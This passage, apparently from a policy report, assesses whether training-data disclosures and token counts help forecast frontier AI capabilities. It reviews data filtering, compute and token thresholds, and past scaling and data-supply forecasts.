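A developer could also improve one dangerous skill without visibly changing the size of the dataset, by adding a few million tokens of specialised text or a few thousand expert-written examples. OpenAI says in both filings that it worked with experienced professionals to create training data on real-world work. That data could matter a great deal for some professional skills and still be a negligible share of a total of more than 10 trillion tokens.

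A useful disclosure would cover which hazardous subjects the developer filtered, how much text it removed and how it checked the result. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed frontier developers' public statements and found that several developers mentioned filtering harmful content before training, but none gave precise details on any of these points.

### What filtering can't rule out

Even a full description of a filter would only lower the probability that a model is dangerous, because a model can use information it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what the filter removed. The researchers point out that people could use the same search tool themselves, in which case the model adds less. This is less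 reassuring if the model can also explain what it finds and use it to make plans.

Later training can also restore missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But that is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a capable group could go further. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Researchers have also partly restored Evo 2's missing abilities by fine-tuning it. For open-weight models, a training-data summary written on release day therefore describes only the version that the developer released.

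General reasoning is probably the biggest problem for a forecaster, because a strong model may work out from ordinary textbooks what a weak one would have to read in a specialised paper (Gupta and colleagues' "derivation"). O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Skill at finding software flaws seems closer to these tendencies, since no small set of documents accounts for it. On Zero Energy, the Astra models found routes that the testers had not put there.

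The evidence also comes from small models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio, and they left the question of how filtering scales to future work. Larger models memorise more of their training data and reason better, so a few documents that get past a filter could matter more in a frontier model than they did in one with 6.9 billion parameters.

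### How many false alarms would a token rule raise?

Few models cross a dangerous-capability threshold, so most of the models a broad rule flags will be false alarms. Six of the 11 filings that Maynard compared reported more than 10 trillion text tokens. Suppose that the same share holds among 100 models, and that only two of the 100 can do something dangerous, both of them trained on more than 10 trillion text tokens. A rule that flags every model above that level would flag about 55 models, and 53 of them would be false alarms.

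Before applying the rule, a forecaster would give each model a 2% chance of being over the threshold. A flagged model has a 3.6% chance (2 in 55). In this example, the rule flags both models that are over the threshold, but it also flags 53 of the 98 harmless ones, so it hardly narrows the search.

The table compares it with two other rules, using invented figures. In this example, 20 of the 100 models used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, again including both dangerous ones, and a quick test is right 90% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike.

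| Rule | Models flagged | Dangerous models among them | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every model | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Over 10 trillion text tokens | 55 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP and a positive quick test | 3.6 on average | 1.8 on average | 50% |

If a full evaluation takes a team two weeks, the token rule requires 110 weeks of work and the compute rule 40. Adding the quick test to the compute rule reduces the 40 weeks to about seven, plus the time for 20 quick tests, but the combination misses an average of 0.2 of the two dangerous models. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed model could do. All three rules would do worse if one of the dangerous models were a small specialised one like Evo 2, because the token and compute rules would both miss it.

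The token rule flags all seven frontier models whose filings were compared earlier, so it would not narrow the search among them.

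## How past forecasts turned out

OpenAI and Meta have predicted a large model's results by training much smaller versions. Their forecasts were accurate but relied on experiments that outsiders can't run.

### Developers forecasting their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the loss that the finished model would have on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. It had trained a series of models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

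L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also recorded forecasts of how often it would solve the programming problems in HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, so it only works for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI chose to show in a chart, was very accurate. Most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

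Leaving out the hardest problems matters for safety, because a dangerous ability may be one that no smaller model has shown. Trends can also reverse. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

Outsiders could not have made either forecast, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or dataset construction. A token count alone would not have let them calculate the training compute, C.

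Meta made a similar forecast before it trained Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta first used small runs to choose the model's size. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP, found the best size for each budget and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. An outsider who knew the compute and applied the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have guessed about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens.

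Meta then used the two-step method to predict the model's score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. It fitted the curve from compute to the probability of the right answer using only the small runs. It fitted the curve from that probability to the score using the small runs and its Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The forecast was only slightly too low.

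Meta shows a forecast for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge. Llama 3 405B's score on it was easy to forecast because the range of plausible scores was narrow. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% in 2023, and even the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 83.4%. The finished 405B model scored 96.9%.

In another of Meta's experiments, adding training questions from GSM8K near the end of training improved the eight-billion-parameter model's score on that test by 24%, but made almost no difference to the largest model's score. Anyone who had forecast the same improvement for the largest model would have overestimated its score considerably.

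Token counts can be very useful when a developer keeps everything else the same. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) tested this directly with forecasts that used 20 times less compute than the models they predicted. The relative error was 0.05% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. It was 3.6% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which would be 1.8 percentage points on a true value of 50%. The smaller model was trained on about 640 tokens per parameter, so the method worked even with heavy overtraining.

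### What outsiders could predict from compute

To make forecasts, outsiders usually have to compare models that different companies built in different ways. David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well this works in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). He used eleven kinds of models, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute, and predicted scores for models with about ten times as much compute as those in the fit. His forecasts missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks from the wider BIG-Bench collection.

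An average is easier to predict because larger gains than expected on some tasks partly cancel out smaller gains than expected on others. This doesn't help a regulator worried about one skill, such as finding software flaws. Ten times the compute is also a fairly short step. In their Pythia backtest, Schaeffer and colleagues found that forecasts became unreliable when the gap grew beyond about a hundredfold, even with identical training data and methods.

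Epoch AI often lacks the information to calculate the compute used to train recent closed models, so it estimates compute from their benchmark scores, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Using these estimates to repeat Owen's test of whether compute predicts scores would also be circular. A published token count avoids this circularity for open-weight models.

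### When would human text run out?

The best-known forecast about training data, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), compared the growth of training sets with the growth of available text to estimate when developers would have used it all. For high-quality text, the median date was mid-2024 if datasets kept growing at their historical rate, and early 2024 if they grew in line with available compute. The later of the two 90% intervals ended in September 2025. Low-quality text would last until the 2030s or 2040s.

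Developers did not run out of training text by the forecast dates. The forecast had put the whole stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, but Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion in 2025.

The forecast was wrong because it underestimated the supply of text. It was about right on dataset growth, as the largest datasets did reach about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gave two reasons for the low estimate of supply. The researchers had assumed that about half of high-quality text would come from sources such as books and scientific papers, but carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful. This raised their estimate of the stock fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues' work on repeated data raised it by another factor of two to five.

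The 2022 forecast was also more cautious than its headline result suggests. It described its own assumptions as unrealistic and gave only a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

In their 2024 revision, the researchers estimated the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that datasets would reach the size of the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

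It is unclear whether training datasets are still growing as fast as Villalobos and colleagues estimated, by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 would become 36 trillion a year later, close to Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion. The same rate gives about 155 trillion by December 2026, but the exact counts developers have published more recently are far lower, such as 17 trillion for Apertus 1.5 and about 15 trillion for Kimi K2.5. The leading closed developers may be using much more, but the size bands in their EU disclosures are too broad to show it.

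The researchers also judged which methods might help if text became scarce. They considered synthetic data one of the most promising, and frontier developers now use it widely. They were less hopeful about better data selection because its measured gains had been modest. This now looks too pessimistic, because Patel and Han later measured large gains from better datasets in small models.

### Data and compute up to 2028

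A forecast posted online in December 2024 was based on the supply of text and plans for new data centres. At the time, several companies had clusters of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each cluster could train a model with roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. The forecaster expected models trained with about this much compute to become ubiquitous in 2025.

Such models did appear. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But few others are known to have used that much. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were smaller than the best size for the compute labs had in 2024. It predicts that newer server hardware will make larger models easier to offer to customers in 2026.

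The December 2024 forecast also expected training systems of about one gigawatt, each costing $30 billion to $50 billion, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's overview of the field, which includes data from July 2026, lists the largest known AI data centre at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. Amazon built it at New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses it. The predicted power and cost were therefore about right, though the site may not have reached that size until after 2025. The forecast implied computing power equal to about 1.25 million H100 chips, but the site has the equivalent of about 700,000.

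The boldest prediction was that developers would start using these clusters to train models with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. The largest known training run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the predicted size. A lab could have completed a larger run in secret, but Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, so a general move to the predicted scale is unlikely. The forecast estimated how much compute a cluster could supply to one run, which was a poor guide to how much developers would use.

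The forecaster assumed that 50 trillion tokens of useful text were available. Five passes over that text would give 250 trillion tokens, enough to train a model with about 4.2 trillion parameters at 60 tokens per parameter, using 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Fifteen passes would allow about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with some loss of quality. The forecaster concluded that a shortage of text would not seriously interfere with training below 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No known training run has come close to that amount, so nobody has tested the claim.

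The longer schedule would make fifteen passes over 50 trillion tokens, for a total of 750 trillion tokens seen. Using the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, these are estimated to be only as useful as about 510 trillion unique tokens. In a later post, *Slowdown After 2028*, the same forecaster expects natural text to run out around 2029.

### How many models would pass the legal thresholds?

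Kumar and Manning (2025) made a forecast that is easier to score. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, they predicted how many models would exceed 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP each year, with a 90% interval for every number.

Kumar and Manning started with the total compute available for AI and assumed that it would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They also assumed that developers would spend 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 on training models for release. The largest model each year would take between 5% and 50% of this training compute, and the rest would be divided among models of different sizes as it had been since 2017. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values to get their intervals.

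The table compares their forecasts with the models that Epoch AI has identified. The counts are cumulative.

| Threshold | Forecast for end of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Known models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 33 by about mid-2025 |
| Over 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 3: Grok 3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4 |

The forecast for the lower threshold was on course in mid-2025. Epoch AI's count of models above it rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 about six months later. At that rate, the count would reach roughly 42 by the end of 2025, close to the median forecast.

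But the count is uncertain. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical compute estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. One, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out.

At the higher threshold, the forecast looks too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the plausible range extends down to 5 × 10²⁵. Without that model, the known total would be two, below the interval for the end of 2025. In May 2025, Epoch AI similarly forecast about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. In its conservative scenario, the total reached about 10 by the start of 2027. Undisclosed training runs could bring the true number closer to these forecasts, but there seems to be no comparable count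 of models released up to late 2026.

When Kumar and Manning also checked their method against past data, their 90% intervals contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. They had set up the method using data from those same years, which weakens this evidence. Their estimate of 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 was close to the 24 that Epoch AI found, but they had used the size of that year's largest model as an input.

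### Llama 4 and its rivals

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives a clearer test of token counts because Meta published them for two closely related models. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's figures of about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. Both models use 17 billion parameters for each token, but *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists 109 billion total parameters for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick.

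Scout had almost twice as many training tokens as Maverick and, by the 6ND rule, almost twice the compute. Yet Meta reported that Scout scored 57.2% and Maverick 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Ranking the two models by tokens or compute would have put them in the wrong order.

The next table adds three Chinese open-weight models, using the token counts and scores their developers reported. All scores are for versions that answer without a long chain of reasoning.

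| Model | Tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 17 billion | 109 billion | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 36 trillion | 22 billion | 235 billion | 62.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 trillion | 17 billion | 400 billion | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 671 billion | 68.4% |

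A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Scout is first by tokens and fifth by score, which gives a squared difference of 16. The others give 4 for Qwen3, 1 for Maverick, 9 for Kimi K2 and 4 for DeepSeek-V3. The total is 34, so ρ is 1 − 204/120, or −0.7. In this group, models with more training tokens tended to score lower.

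Five models are too few to show that this is a general pattern. Of the 120 possible orderings of five models, 14 would give a correlation of −0.7 or lower, so chance would produce such a result about 12% of the time. The correlation also depends on which version of a model is used. Qwen3 scored 71.1% with reasoning switched on, and using that score would change the correlation to −0.3, even though the pretraining data is the same.

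Total parameters predict the five models' scores much better than tokens do, with a rank correlation of 0.9. But it is easy to find a good predictor for five models after seeing their scores, and total parameters might do worse on the next five.

Unlike the other counts, Llama 4's include images and video, so they don't show how much text the models were trained on. Meta also reported that the overall training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens, more than double Llama 3's, but didn't explain how that figure related to the separate counts for the two Llama 4 models.

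Scout's larger dataset also did not guarantee it a good reception. Meta advertised that Scout could handle inputs of up to 10 million tokens, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that early users saw its performance begin to decline at 32,000. Anyone who expected Scout to excel because it was trained on a record number of tokens would have been disappointed. The EU size bands would not have helped either, since all five models were trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and so fall in the same band.

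### No recorded forecasts from the EU summaries

No one appears to have recorded a forecast of a model's abilities based on its EU public summary. Most large developers published their first summaries only in the summer of 2026, so forecasters have had little opportunity to make one.

Nobody has tried the method, so it has not failed. The identical size bands are a good reason to expect little from it, but other parts of the filings might improve a forecast slightly.

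In a simple, fair trial, a forecaster would predict a model's ECI with and without the developer's summary whenever a developer files one before outsiders can test the model. The forecaster would then check which prediction was closer to the measured ECI.

Small improvements would take a long time to detect. If the filing improved the prediction in 60% of cases, a forecaster would need about 150 models to have an 80% chance of showing that this was more than luck. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found only 80 summaries, many of which arrived too late for such a test.

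### Which forecasts people remember

Published successes give too favourable a picture of forecasting because a company can show an accurate prediction in a launch report and leave out the others. If it forecast ten benchmarks, with errors that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, its best forecast would typically miss by only about 0.4 points. OpenAI did describe its inaccurate forecast for the easiest problems, but it published its GPT-4 forecasts together with the results, so outsiders could not see the forecasts beforehand. Marin's forecast is stronger evidence because the project announced it before training.

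People remember outsiders' prediction that text would run out by 2026 partly because it was alarming and wrong. Few people probably kept track of another outside forecast, that datasets would grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, even though it did well for at least the following year.

Many other predictions are too vague to score. A prediction that larger models will become ubiquitous, or will have an impact late in the year, doesn't specify how many models or what kind of impact. Even a precise probability can't be judged alone, only alongside many others from the same person. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall AI scaling. No stall has followed, but that outcome is also consistent with an estimate of 1% or 40%.

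The forecasts below are therefore a set of examples, and the share that succeeded is not a success rate for the method.

| Forecast | Published | Inputs | Prediction | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4's loss | 2023 | its own runs with up to 1/10,000 of the compute | final loss on company code | very accurate | same training methods at every size |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 on HumanEval | 2023 | its own runs with up to 1/1,000 of the compute | pass rates for six groups of problems | mostly accurate, too high for the easiest group | same methods, and no forecast for the 15 hardest problems |
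| Meta: Llama 3 405B | 2024 | its own small runs, plus Llama 2 | score on ARC Challenge | slightly too low | same data mixture, and a test near its maximum score |
| Owen's backtest | 2024 | compute of existing models | scores at about ten times the compute | average error of 6 points for a group of tasks, 18 for single tasks | surprises partly cancel out in an average |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 2022 | dataset growth and text supply | high-quality text used up around 2024 | wrong | underestimated filtered web text and repetition |
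| Villalobos and colleagues | 2024 | revised growth and supply | all public text used up between 2026 and 2032 | still open | frontier dataset sizes are secret |
| Online forecast: data centres | December 2024 | construction plans | one-gigawatt training systems by the end of 2025 | about right on power and cost, timing unclear | construction was already under way |
| Online forecast: training runs | December 2024 | capacity of those systems | models with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 | none known | labs did not put all their capacity into one run |
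| Kumar and Manning: over 10²⁵ FLOP | April 2025 | growth and division of compute | 32 to 64 models by the end of 2025 | on course at mid-year | recent trends continued |
| Kumar and Manning: over 10²⁶ FLOP | April 2025 | growth and division of compute | 3 to 11 models by the end of 2025 | two or three known | fewer very large runs than expected, or undisclosed ones |
| Epoch AI: over 10²⁶ FLOP | May 2025 | investment, hardware and model counts | about 10 models by the start of 2026 | two or three known | fewer very large runs than expected, or undisclosed ones |
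| Ranking by tokens: Llama 4 and rivals | after the fact | published token counts | more tokens, higher score | rank correlation of −0.7 | differences in model size, data and post-training |
| EU public summaries | none found | size bands and descriptions | none | untested | most filings are recent, and many came late |
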